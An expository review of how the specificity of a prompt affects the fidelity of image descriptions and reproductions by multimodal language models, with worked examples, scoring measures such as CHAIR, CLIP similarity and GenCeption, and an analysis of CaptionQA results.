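# Prompt specificity and the fidelity of image reproduction by multimodal language models

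## What does it mean to reproduce an image, and what makes a prompt specific?

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input, and some such models also output images. A user can ask one to reproduce a picture, which here means making an output that restores the picture's content. The output may be a description from which another program draws, a piece of drawing code, or a new picture. How much of the original is preserved depends on both the model and the request, which can run from two words to a page. Prompt specificity is how much detail a request gives about what the output must contain and how exact it must be. If specific requests lead to markedly better reproductions, people who rely on machine-written descriptions have an easy way to improve them, but people who test models will find low scores harder to interpret, since these may be due as much to the wording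 of the test as to the model.

Take an invented image. Three red mugs stand in a row to the left of a blue teapot, the middle mug is chipped, and there is nothing else in the picture. Its facts fall into four kinds:

- Objects: there are mugs; there is a teapot.
- Attributes, the properties of a thing: the mugs are red; the teapot is blue; one mug is chipped.
- Relationships, how things stand to one another: the mugs form a row; the row is to the left of the teapot; the chipped mug is between the other two.
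- Multiplicities, how many of each thing there are: three mugs; one teapot.

That makes ten facts, or twelve if we count the redness of each mug separately. Suppose a model returns "three red mugs, a blue teapot and a spoon". This reply contains six of the ten facts, so its completeness (the share of the image's facts that the reproduction contains) is 60%. Counted the same way, the reply contains eight claims, since the spoon adds an object and a number. Six of them are true, so its accuracy (the share of the reproduction's contents that are true of the image) is 75%. The spoon is a hallucination, meaning content in the output that is not in the image. Photographs have no agreed list of facts, so measuring fidelity requires its own methods.

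### Three routes to a reproduction

Reproducing an image through language requires a describer, which puts the image into words, and a generator, which draws from those words. *GenCeption* (Cao, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) bases a test on a party game in which players alternately describe and draw. A model describes an image, a generator draws from the description, the model describes the drawing, and the researchers track how far the pictures drift from the original. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026), the generator never sees the target image, but the describer sees both the target and the latest drawing. For up to ten turns, the describer sends a new instruction of at most 200 tokens (word fragments) to correct the drawing.

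Details of an image can be lost at four points when one model describes it and another generates a picture from the description. The describer may fail to perceive a detail, such as a chip in a mug. It may perceive the chip but omit it, because a tight length limit or a casual request makes the chip seem unimportant. Its wording may be less precise than what it perceived, with "a few mugs" for three or "beside" for "to the left of". Finally, the generator may draw four mugs from a text that specifies three. It is hard to tell from the finished picture alone where an error arose. Hakimov and colleagues treat perceiving a difference and putting it into words as separate demands on the describer, and they pair each describer with each generator so that they can compare describers without also comparing generators.

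A description can also leave out the colour of the mugs, but a colour picture has to show it. Given "three mugs and a teapot", a generator must paint the mugs some colour, and it will sometimes happen to choose red, as in the original. A gap in the description therefore produces either a lucky match or a false detail. *ScaleCap* (2025) judges captions by regenerating pictures from them, on the reasoning that errors or missing detail in a caption will make the picture less like the original. That holds on average over many images, but the result for a single picture also depends on luck and the generator's own mistakes.

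A model can also write drawing code, most often SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. Ordinary software then turns the code into a picture. Code leaves less room for vagueness than prose does, since three mugs require three drawn shapes and "left of" becomes a pair of coordinates. The software draws the code almost faultlessly, so the difficulty lies in writing it. *VCode* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of image-to-SVG conversion, attributes the weakness of the models it tested to three causes: a full picture takes thousands of tokens of code, the model writes without seeing what the code will look like when drawn, and irregular outlines, such as the edge of a dog, demand exact numbers for details that language models capture poorly. The body of a mug is an easy shape by this standard, but the chip is a small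 irregular notch, and a model might well perceive it, decide to include it and then put it in the wrong place.

On the remaining route, the model outputs the image itself, so no description has to pass between two systems. Visual information can still be lost at the start, when a model that both reads and produces images converts its input into an internal code. *Twins* (2026) calls this loss a critical bottleneck, especially for encoders that keep only meaning or compress the image into a limited set of discrete tokens. The same paper presents an encoder that restores photographs about as well as dedicated image-compression networks do, so the loss depends on the encoder's design and is not inherent to the route.

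Even Gemini 3 Pro Image, a capable Google model also known as Nano Banana Pro, reinterprets a reference image instead of copying it, according to *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026). In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a prompt that leaves little to interpretation: "Produce an exact replica of the provided image, with no alterations." They then fed each output back in as the next input. The model almost always cropped the picture at the first step, and a cartoon character's red, orange, purple and blue eyes soon became only red and blue.

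Two of their cases suggest that the same model can lose information at different stages. With the eyes, the summary of the model's reasoning mentioned only red and blue, which points to a loss in perception or selection. In another run, they asked for one more apple on a table that held seven. The summary included the correct count of seven and the new total of eight, but the picture still showed seven, which points to a loss in the drawing. These diagnoses are tentative because such summaries only partially record what the model computed.

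### A ladder of requests

For the mug image, requests of rising specificity might run like this:

1. "Describe this."
2. "Describe this image in detail."
3. "Describe every object in this image and its attributes."
4. "Describe every object in this image, its attributes, where it stands relative to the others, and how many there are of each kind."

The requests get longer as they become more specific, but length is a poor indicator of what has changed. A longer prompt may do any of four things, and the results of an experiment that mixes them will be hard to interpret.

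A prompt may ask only for more length. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a caption can stand in for its image, compared four prompts. One asked for "a very short caption", another asked for "a very long and detailed caption", and a third was identical to the second request on the ladder. None of these three mentions colours, positions or counts.

Their fourth prompt lists headings for kinds of content, such as object presence and colour, and tells the model to skip any that do not apply. It does not ask for length, but a model that works through the list may well write more, so a gain could come from the headings or just from the extra words. The headings also come from the same scheme that the researchers used to write the test questions, so the prompt reveals the topics of the questions, though not the answers.

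A prompt may also state a purpose or a standard. Hakimov and colleagues open their reconstruction game by requesting enough detail for an image generator to reproduce the picture, and leave the describer to work out what that takes. Cao and colleagues combine a standard with named content. They request a description "thorough enough to guide a professional in recreating this image", in under 500 words, and list colours, shapes, positions, styles, texts and relationships as content to include. The list omits the number of objects, so a describer would have to infer from the purpose that it matters whether a picture shows three mugs or four. A purpose clause like this can be added to a prompt at any step of the ladder.

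A prompt may also supply facts about the image. "Describe the three red mugs and the blue teapot, and say which mug is chipped" contains most of its own answer. A model could repeat the number, both colours and the existence of a chip without having perceived any of them. The request therefore doesn't belong on the ladder, however specific it looks, and a good result is little evidence of how the model reads images. Even a question about "the mugs" reveals that the image contains mugs.

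In practice, researchers often blur these distinctions. To caption its large image collection, *MONET* (2026) gave two models only the instruction "Describe this image", but asked a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for details of the main objects, their relationships, the scene and the style. *MONET* notes that a prompt's phrasing can significantly affect a caption's style, length and content. Differences between the third model's captions and the others' may therefore come from the model, the prompt or both.

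### Specificity and paraphrase

A paraphrase rewords a prompt without changing what it requests. More precisely, two prompts are paraphrases if exactly the same outputs satisfy both, such as "Describe this image" and "Give a description of this picture." One prompt is more specific than another if it allows only some of the outputs that the other allows. For example, "Some mugs and a teapot" satisfies the least specific prompt on the ladder but not the most specific one.

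A small edit to a prompt can change the task. In *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) asked models for "the typical characteristics of this cat breed", then replaced "this cat breed" with "this image" and kept the rest of the sentence the same. For one photograph, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered the breed question with words like "gentle" and "independent", while its answer to the image question included shoes, a carpet and a wooden door. The edit changes very few words, but the two questions call for different answers, and the original wording also tells the model that it is looking at a cat.

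Researchers have mostly studied prompt specificity on text. *DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) defines it as how detailed or vague a prompt is. Kim made vaguer versions of 30 reasoning problems by having a language model "remove guidance and constraints". With plain prompting, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.60 on the vaguest versions to 0.83 on the most detailed, and o3-mini's rose from 0.34 to 0.68. However, nobody checked the rewritten problems by hand, and a mathematics problem cut to half its length may have lost a number needed to solve it. Part of the gain could therefore come from facts that the detailed versions included and the vaguer ones lacked. Kim also measures specificity by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. This measure is doubtful because an oddly phrased vague request would score high on it.

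A cleaner design varies specificity and wording separately. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) wrote ten variants of a minimal prompt and ten of a prompt that states the task and the permitted answers, then tested them on open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, specificity mainly made the results less sensitive to wording. Accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal variants and by only 2 to 3% across the well-specified ones, while average accuracy rose by about 3%. On a news-classification task, however, the well-specified prompts did worse for every model under one of the two scoring methods.

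Researchers don't yet use terms in this area consistently. Prompt sensitivity, in the broad sense, is how much a score changes when the prompt changes but the test items stay the same. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) uses that term only for rewordings of an equivalent task, and uses "specification fragility" for cases where a model breaks down because the task was left vague or implicit.

### Why a weak result after a vague request is ambiguous

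Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or training to get a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line, and choosing the best of several answers. Capability is what a model can do under some suitable elicitation, while measured performance is what it did under the elicitation the tester used. Cognitive science draws a similar line between competence and performance, which *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates with a student who knows the material but fails the exam because of anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example for models, in which a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities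 it assigns to the possible answers. How much elicitation counts as suitable is an open question because there will always be some further way to improve a model's result, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration.

If a model answers "Describe this" with "Some red mugs beside a teapot", it leaves out the chip, the number of mugs and the colour of the teapot. The model may have perceived none of these details, or it may have perceived them all and given the kind of short answer that people usually want from a two-word request. The reply is a correct response to the request in either case, so it doesn't show which happened. This prompt fits the definition of underspecification in *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi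 and colleagues, 2025), which is leaving out essential requirements so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible.

They also tested how often GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met requirements that the prompt did not state, using three text tasks. In 41.1% of these cases, the models almost always met the unstated requirement. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which the models met it by 22.6%. Format requirements were the easiest to guess. Requirements that apply only under some condition were much harder, and the models guessed 22.9% of them. "Mention damage if there is any" is a conditional requirement, so if the pattern carries over to images, the chip is the detail in the mug picture that a model is most likely to leave out when the request is vague.

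A more specific request removes some of the ambiguity. If the model reports the chip when the prompt asks for the condition of each object, it had perceived the chip, or at least could when directed to look. If it still doesn't report the chip, it may have failed to perceive it or failed to follow the instruction. An even more specific prompt, such as "Which mug is chipped?", tells the model that there is a chip, and a model that had perceived no damage could still pick the middle mug by chance one time in three.

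## How is the faithfulness of a reproduction measured?

An experimenter who wants to know whether a more specific request helps has to score the replies, and the choice of score can affect the result. For an image with a complete list of facts, like the picture of the mugs, the experimenter can calculate completeness and accuracy directly. Researchers usually call completeness recall and accuracy precision. A third score, F1, combines the two and stays close to the lower of them:

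F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The caption "three red mugs" contains three of the mug picture's ten facts and nothing false, so its precision is 1.0, its recall 0.3 and its F1 0.46. The caption "three red mugs in a row to the left of a blue teapot, and a spoon" contains ten claims. Eight are true and distinct, and the two about the spoon are false. It omits two facts, the chip and the position of the chipped mug. Its precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.8.

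F1 ranks the detailed caption far higher, but it penalises omissions and inventions equally, and readers differ on which is worse. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which some visually impaired people preferred coverage and others correctness. F1 can also stay almost the same when a model's behaviour changes. A caption with seven true facts and no errors would score 0.82, close to the score of the caption with the spoon, so a prompt that made a model more cautious might appear to have had no effect.

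Scores also depend on the counting rules. If the detailed caption repeated that the mugs are red and the teapot blue, counting the repeats as new claims would give ten true claims out of twelve and raise precision from 0.80 to 0.83. If the list of facts had a separate entry for each mug's redness, "three red mugs" would cover five of twelve facts, and its recall would rise from 0.30 to 0.42. Scores from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare, though two prompts scored under the same rules can still be compared.

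### Scoring a description claim by claim

For photographs, researchers have to build a substitute for the list of facts. In *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), GPT-4o splits a caption into statements too small to divide further and marks each one true or false against the image and a reference description. Precision is the share marked true. Recall is the share of human-checked questions about the image that a judge can answer from the caption without seeing the image. For one photograph of a wooden sign, the judge could answer the same 20 of 23 questions from each of three captions, so recall alone would have ranked them equal even though they differed greatly in length and precision.

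Separate scores also help explain why errors fall. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses 160 images with human-written captions and counts hallucinated claims and missing facts separately. If a change in training reduces hallucinations while missing facts hold steady, the model is probably interpreting the image more accurately, but if missing facts rise, it may just be making fewer claims. The same comparison works for a prompt that tells a model to leave out uncertain details.

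CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, is older and checks only the names of objects. It has two forms:

- CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

The software maps words in the caption onto 80 kinds of object from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, so that "player" counts as a person. It then looks for each object in both COCO's labels and the captions people wrote for the photograph. It uses both because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, while people often leave out objects the labels include.

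One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph with no bench. One of the three objects it mentions is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 0.33 and CHAIRs is 1. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a widely used measure that compares a caption's wording with that of human captions, while a correct caption that doesn't mention a bench scored only 0.54.

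For a single caption, CHAIRi is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. It does not count errors in number or color, so "four blue mugs" would get a perfect score for an image of three red ones. It does not count omissions either. Rohrbach and colleagues chose this deliberately because they regarded a caption as a summary, but a reproduction should be complete. To account for omissions, *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a study of detailed captions, pairs CHAIRi with the share of objects in the reference captions that the new caption mentions.

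CHAIRs also tends to rise with the number of objects a caption mentions, which makes it hard to compare prompts that produce different amounts of text. Suppose each object mention has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A caption with three mentions then has a 14% chance of containing a hallucination, and one with twelve mentions has a 46% chance. A request for more detail that raised the number of mentions from three to twelve would more than triple CHAIRs, even with the same error rate per mention.

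### Comparing pictures by pixels

When the reproduction is a picture, the simplest measure is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. It suits copies that should line up exactly with the original but works badly for most others. For example, if the original shows one mug on a plain background, a copy that leaves the mug out has errors only where the mug should be. A copy with a perfect mug just beside the right place has errors both there and where the mug now stands, so it gets a worse score than the copy with no mug.

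In *StarVector*, Rodriguez, Puri and colleagues compare the model of the same name, a multimodal language model that turns pictures into SVG drawing code, with LIVE, a method that approximates a picture with many fitted curves. For a drawing of a planet, StarVector's MSE was 0.0090, more than seven times LIVE's 0.0012. But StarVector had preserved the planet's colour gradient and clean lines, and its poor score came from small misalignments. A measure based on features from DINOv2, an image-recognition network, favoured StarVector, with 0.9692 against LIVE's 0.9186. The researchers add that plain backgrounds make pixel scores misleadingly good, since even an empty drawing matches most of a mostly white icon.

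Thirty people also made 1,948 judgements of the drawings. Pixel error (MSE) had almost no correlation with these judgements (0.06 and −0.10), while the correlations for the DINOv2 score were about 0.62 in magnitude. StarVector had an advantage on the DINOv2 score because it produced five candidates for each picture and kept the one that scored highest. The human judgements are therefore better evidence than the DINOv2 scores that pixel error ranked the drawings wrongly.

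Other measures of visual similarity are less literal than MSE but have similar faults. *A Novel Image Similarity Metric for Scene Composition Structure* (2025) tested SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and LPIPS, which compares features inside a neural network. Both penalised blur and noise that didn't change the arrangement of the scene, so a blurry copy with the right number of mugs could score worse than a sharp copy with the wrong number.

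### Comparing pictures by embeddings

An image generator that works from a description will almost never match the original pixel for pixel, so researchers usually compare embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a picture. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the embeddings of the original and the copy, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *ChartE³* (2026), a benchmark for chart editing, applies this formula with two common encoders: CLIP, trained to match pictures to text, and DINO, trained on pictures alone.

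CLIP similarity reflects the general content of a picture much better than its details. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) built 1,776 pairs of pictures that differ by one edit, such as a changed colour, count or position. The mean CLIP similarity within a pair was 0.986, compared with 0.609 for pictures of unrelated scenes. On average, one wrong detail therefore lowered the score by less than 4% of the difference between a perfect copy and an unrelated picture. The average covers sixteen kinds of edit, so the figure for counts alone may differ somewhat.

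This is why the score can barely change when three mugs become four. Both pictures contain red mugs, a blue teapot and the same table, and the embedding compresses all of it into one vector. CLIP's training may add to the problem, because a text such as "mugs and a teapot" fits both pictures equally well and so doesn't train the network to separate them. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched large image collections for pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. Quantity was one of nine kinds of difference that recurred among these pairs. The researchers selected only pairs that DINOv2 separated and CLIP did not, so the result doesn't show how often DINOv2 would detect a miscount.

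Attributes can also attach to the wrong object. Delisle and Perona tested whether 22 encoders that embed both pictures and text could match two near-identical pictures to their two captions. When the pictures differed by a swap of two objects' colours, 21 of the encoders succeeded on at most 5.8% of pairs, compared with 16.7% for guessing. An embedding score is therefore a poor check on whether the mugs are red and the teapot blue or the other way round. It may also miss changes in layout. *A Novel Image Similarity Metric for Scene Composition Structure* found that CLIP similarity hardly changed when a picture was turned by 90 degrees.

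DINO features did well in the StarVector comparison, but that result may not hold for photographs. *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) studied inserting objects into photographs and found that CLIP and DINOv2 scores both correlated poorly with human preferences. The scores were often higher for the visibly less realistic picture, because they were not very sensitive to lighting, shadows and reflections. An experimenter would need to check an embedding score against human judgement on the kind of image being studied.

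### Redrawing as a test of the description

ScaleCap judges a caption by the picture that an image generator draws from it. This method doesn't need a list of facts, only a measure of similarity to the original image, such as an embedding score. *Do DALL-E and Flamingo Understand Each Other?* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of the method. It used the captioning model BLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion because Flamingo and DALL-E weren't publicly available. BLIP wrote ten captions for each image, Stable Diffusion drew one picture from each caption, and the researchers ranked the pictures by CLIP or DINO similarity to the original.

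Captions that led to closer pictures also agreed better with captions that people had written. Keeping the caption that led to the closest picture, instead of sampling one at random, raised the mean CIDEr score from 74.1 to 80.3 on NoCaps, a set of images that includes unusual objects, and from 90.1 to 92.0 on COCO.

The finding supports redrawing as a way to choose among short captions from one model. It is weaker support for comparing prompts, because all ten captions came from the same model in the same setting and none came from a more specific request. CIDEr also measures agreement with human captions, which are usually brief, and *The Devil is in the EOS* found CIDEr highly unreliable for detailed captions. A description that mentions the chip in the mug could produce a closer picture and still score lower because no human caption mentioned the chip.

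GenCeption, the describe-and-draw test from Cao and colleagues, repeats the cycle over several rounds. If s(t) is the cosine similarity between the original and the drawing from round t, the score after T rounds is

GC@T = (1·s(1) + 2·s(2) + … + T·s(T)) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + T)

Later rounds count for more because the test is meant to measure how far the pictures drift. In one example, GPT-4V's drawings had similarities of 0.569, 0.362 and 0.271 over three rounds. GC@3 is then (1 × 0.569 + 2 × 0.362 + 3 × 0.271) ÷ 6, or 0.351.

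Cao and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest mean GC@3, at 0.368, and LLaVA-7B had the lowest, at 0.225. On a smaller set of images, human descriptions reached a GC@1 of 0.588, compared with 0.483 for GPT-4V, the best model on that set. These models are now old, so the results are useful mainly for understanding the method.

GC@1 and GC@3 had a correlation of 0.99 across the models, so the extra rounds barely changed the ranking. The choice of generator had a large effect on some scores. On pictures of program code, Gemini 1.5 Pro's descriptions scored 0.364 when DALL·E 3 drew them and 0.177 when Imagen 2 did. The overall ranking of the models hardly changed with the generator, which suggests that comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell from a high score which skills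 produced it. A model might count the mugs correctly without scoring noticeably higher, because the generator drew the wrong number or the embedding barely changed with the count.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MMGenBench*, use a single round, which avoids compounding errors, and cross-check their results with four generators. They compare embeddings because randomness in the generators makes pixel-level agreement unrealistic. However, embeddings are insensitive to small factual errors.

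### Asking questions of the reproduction

A more direct way to test whether a reproduction preserves a particular fact is to ask about it. The experimenter writes questions about the original, gives a model only the reproduction, and checks its answers. The reproduction can be a caption, as in CaptionQA, or rendered drawing code, as in VCode. If the original shows four mugs and the reproduction shows three, asking "How many mugs are there?" reveals an error that a general similarity score might barely reflect. The experimenter can also sort the questions by topic to find out whether a prompt improved counts, colours or positions.

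The method misses added objects that no question covers, such as a spoon that isn't in the original. The answering model can also answer correctly by luck or from background knowledge. *Eyes Wide Shut?* limits this by asking about two similar images with different answers and giving credit only if the model gets both right, which cuts the success rate of guessing on a two-choice question from one in two to one in four. If the reproduction is a picture, the answering model may also misread it, which lowers the score of a faithful copy.

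### Model judges and the bias towards length

A quicker method is to show a model the original and the reproduction and ask for an overall score. The score depends on how the model weighs different faults. One judging prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL*, for instance, asks for a score from 0 to 10 and tells the model to penalise hallucination more than omission.

Judges also tend to favour longer outputs, which is a serious problem here because specific requests usually produce longer replies. Most of the evidence reviewed in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, by the data-curation company DatologyAI (2026), comes from chat. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat answers, correcting for length raised agreement with rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The review notes that judges of images and text also prefer longer outputs, but nobody has yet cleanly measured how much this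 inflates scores in vision-language tests. An experimenter can reduce the risk by comparing replies of similar length, or by having the judge rule on one claim at a time, since a single claim is short whatever the length of the caption.

The order of the options can also affect a model's judgment. When Delisle and Perona asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of two near-identical pictures matched a caption, it was right 76.5% of the time if the correct picture came first and 30.0% if it came second. They corrected for this by asking every question twice, once in each order. Even then, the best of the three models they tried this way, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched both pictures and both captions correctly in only 42.5% of cases. A judge this inaccurate would often miss a small error in a reproduction, such as an extra mug. In the reconstruction game, Hakimov and colleagues found that even their best automated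 judge reached only slight-to-fair agreement with people.

### Which measure can detect which effect

A more specific prompt can change a reproduction in several ways, and each calls for a different measure.

| Effect of the prompt | Measures that can detect it | Measures likely to miss or misjudge it |
|---|---|---|
| More of the image's facts appear | Recall; questions about the reproduction | Precision; CHAIR |
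| More things appear that aren't in the image | Precision; CHAIRi, for common objects | Questions that don't mention those things |
| A count, colour or position becomes correct | Precision and recall for that kind of fact; targeted questions | CHAIR; CLIP similarity |
| Shapes in drawing code line up better | Pixel error | CLIP similarity |
| The copy has the right subject but different details | Embedding similarity, for the subject only | Pixel error |
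| The text gets longer without new facts | Word count, read beside recall | Overall scores from model judges; CHAIRs |

Suppose asking for numbers changes a caption from "some mugs" to "three mugs". Recall rises by 0.1, since the caption now contains one more of the ten facts, and a question about the number of mugs gets a correct answer. CHAIR doesn't change. If a generator draws an image from each caption, the gain in CLIP similarity might be about 0.014, based on the average edit in CompoSET. Assuming that chance variation between images has a standard deviation of 0.05, an experimenter would need roughly 200 images for an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and more if the generator sometimes happened to draw three mugs from "some mugs".

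## Does asking for more detail make a description more complete?

Asking for more detail makes a description more complete, up to a point. In the most direct test available, captions that models wrote in response to "Describe this image in detail" contained the answers to far more questions about an image than very short captions did. Asking for a very long caption added almost nothing, and giving the models a list of topics to cover made the captions less informative.

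The test is *CaptionQA*, which Yang and colleagues released in November 2025. Its four prompts are named Short, Simple (the request just quoted), Long and Taxonomy-Hinted (the list of headings).

### How CaptionQA scores a caption

The benchmark has 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, or about 50 per image. The images come from four domains: everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages, and "embodied AI" scenes that a robot might have to act in. For each domain, the researchers drew up a taxonomy of the information that someone using the image might need. Together, the four taxonomies have 25 categories and 69 subcategories. The photograph taxonomy puts colour, material, condition and number under attributes, and has a separate category for spatial relationships.

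Three OpenAI models wrote questions for each subcategory. The researchers discarded questions that a language model could answer without the image, merged near-duplicates, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the rest with the image provided. People then reviewed any question where the two models' answers differed from each other or from the intended answer.

To score a caption, the researchers have Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, answer the questions from it. Except on yes/no questions, the model can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption." Each answer earns:

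- 1 if it is correct
- 0 if it is wrong
- 1/K + 0.05 if it is "cannot answer", where K is the number of ordinary options

Most questions have four ordinary options, so "cannot answer" usually scores 0.30. If a question about the mug picture asks how many mugs there are and offers two, three, four or five, the caption "three red mugs" scores 1, "some red mugs" scores 0.30 and "four red mugs" scores 0. The researchers chose this rule to favour a caption that leaves something out over one that misleads, but the preference is weak because a detail raises the expected score whenever it is more than 30% likely to be right.

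The rule also keeps uninformative captions from scoring near zero. Under the Simple prompt, Mistral Small's captions of documents were so unhelpful that the reader chose "cannot answer" about 98% of the time. The reader answered only 2.6% of the questions correctly, yet the captions scored 30.8%.

The same floor also raises the scores of Short captions, which makes the gain from asking for detail look smaller than it is. Averaged over the four domains, GPT-5's Short captions led to 37.7% correct answers but scored 53.9%. Its Simple captions led to 88.7% correct answers and scored 90.3%. The share of correct answers rose by 51 points, while the score rose by only 36.

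### A large gain, then almost none

Across all 24 models, moving from Short to Simple raised the share of correct answers by an average of 33.8 percentage points per category. Moving from Simple to Long raised it by 0.35 points, and no category changed by more than about 2 points.

The captions did get longer. Yang and colleagues give average lengths of 21, 317 and 471 words for Short, Simple and Long in the main paper, and 22, 356 and 510 in the supplement, which also gives 650 for Taxonomy-Hinted. They don't explain the difference, but it hardly affects the conclusion. On either set of figures, the gain per 100 extra words was 10 or 11 points from Short to Simple and about 0.2 from Simple to Long.

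The Short prompt asks for "a very short caption", which rules out most detail, and none of the four prompts is a neutral "Describe this image". The large first gain therefore shows how much information a tight length limit removes, but not how much the words "in detail" add to a request that sets no limit. The second result is also limited, since a Long caption may contain true details that none of the questions cover.

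The gains also varied by subject. Short captions rarely transcribed the text on a product page or the key figures in a financial report, and the categories covering these gained roughly 50 points from the Simple prompt. Embodied AI categories gained 6 to 34 points. Even with the Simple prompt, the reader chose "cannot answer" for about three in ten questions about the attributes of things in photographs, and for a similar share of questions about spatial relationships. A more specific prompt therefore had plenty of room to improve descriptions of both.

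GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B could evidently perceive many of the details they left out of their captions of embodied AI scenes, at least when a question told them where to look. GPT-5 got about 98% of the questions right with the image in view, compared with 84% when it answered the same questions from its own Simple captions. GPT-5 helped to write and check the questions, so it is not a neutral example. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a much weaker open model that had no part in making the benchmark, shows an even larger gap, with about 90% right from the image and 48% from its caption. These results suggest a different explanation for the small gains in embodied AI from that of Yang and colleagues, who attribute them to missing information and conclude that these scenes need better visual understanding than the models have.

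### The hint that backfired

The Taxonomy-Hinted prompt seems well placed to close this gap, since the "perspectives" it lists come from the taxonomy behind the questions.

However, the hint lowered the share of correct answers by an average of 10.8 points compared with Long, with drops in 23 of the 25 categories. Scores rose only for the overall setting of photographs, by 0.4 points, and the visual appearance of products, by 2.0. Scores for attributes (including counts) and spatial relationships in photographs fell, even though the hint named both. The largest drop, 33.1 points, was in specialised document content such as financial figures, equations and legal clauses.

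The size of the loss depended heavily on the model. The main results table in *CaptionQA* can mislead because it shows only the best version of each model family under each prompt. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL lost 16 points from Long to Taxonomy-Hinted, but that table shows a drop of about 10 because its Taxonomy-Hinted score comes from the 8-billion-parameter version. Each row of the table below follows one model at one size. The first four score columns are averages over the four domains.

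| Model | Short | Simple | Long | Hinted | Documents, Long | Documents, Hinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.9 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 86.4 | 88.7 | 81.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4o | 51.7 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 74.9 | 82.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 56.8 | 87.0 | 87.1 | 71.0 | 86.1 | 62.5 |
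| Qwen3-VL 8B | 53.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 77.2 | 86.6 | 70.8 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 54.3 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 65.3 | 78.8 | 51.9 |
| NVLM-D 72B | 48.7 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 | 65.4 | 59.6 |

With the hint, GPT-5 lost 6.6 points overall and 17.6 on documents, where it fell well behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's hinted captions scored only 0.8 points below its Long ones and beat its Simple ones in all four domains. On embodied AI scenes, GPT-5 scored higher with the hint (85.1) than with Long (82.8), and higher still with Simple (86.8).

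Claude's result may differ because its ordinary captions left out more. With the Simple prompt, the reader couldn't answer 35.8% of the questions about embodied AI scenes from Claude's captions, compared with 9.1% from GPT-5's. The hint reduced Claude's figure to 28.8% and raised GPT-5's to 13.1%. A checklist may help a model that would otherwise be brief and hinder one that already writes full descriptions, but a single model is weak evidence for such a rule.

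### Did the models fill in a form?

Yang and colleagues think the models treated the list as a form to fill in. The models copied its layout and put a short phrase under each heading, rather than using the headings as a guide to what to describe. The researchers call this a shift "from content grounding to format imitation" and illustrate it with a fill-in-the-blank style caption from GPT-5.

If this is right, the hinted captions should mostly omit facts rather than get them wrong, and the results fit. For GPT-5 on documents, switching from Long to Taxonomy-Hinted lowered the share of correct answers from 89.1% to 65.4% and raised "cannot answer" from 3.1% to 24.1%. For InternVL3.5 38B, correct answers fell from 74.9% to 37.4% and "cannot answer" rose from 13.4% to 50.4%. Across all models and categories, "cannot answer" rose by 8.8 points, which accounts for most of the 10.8-point loss.

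The hinted captions were the longest, averaging 650 words, yet they contained less usable information. A hint that turns the caption into a form can easily have this effect if many of the words go to headings and to aspects that hardly matter for the image. The number of headings is unclear because Yang and colleagues describe the hint in one place as specific to the domain, which would mean 15 to 22 subcategories, and in another as listing all 69. With 69 headings, an average caption would have only about nine words for each, including the heading itself.

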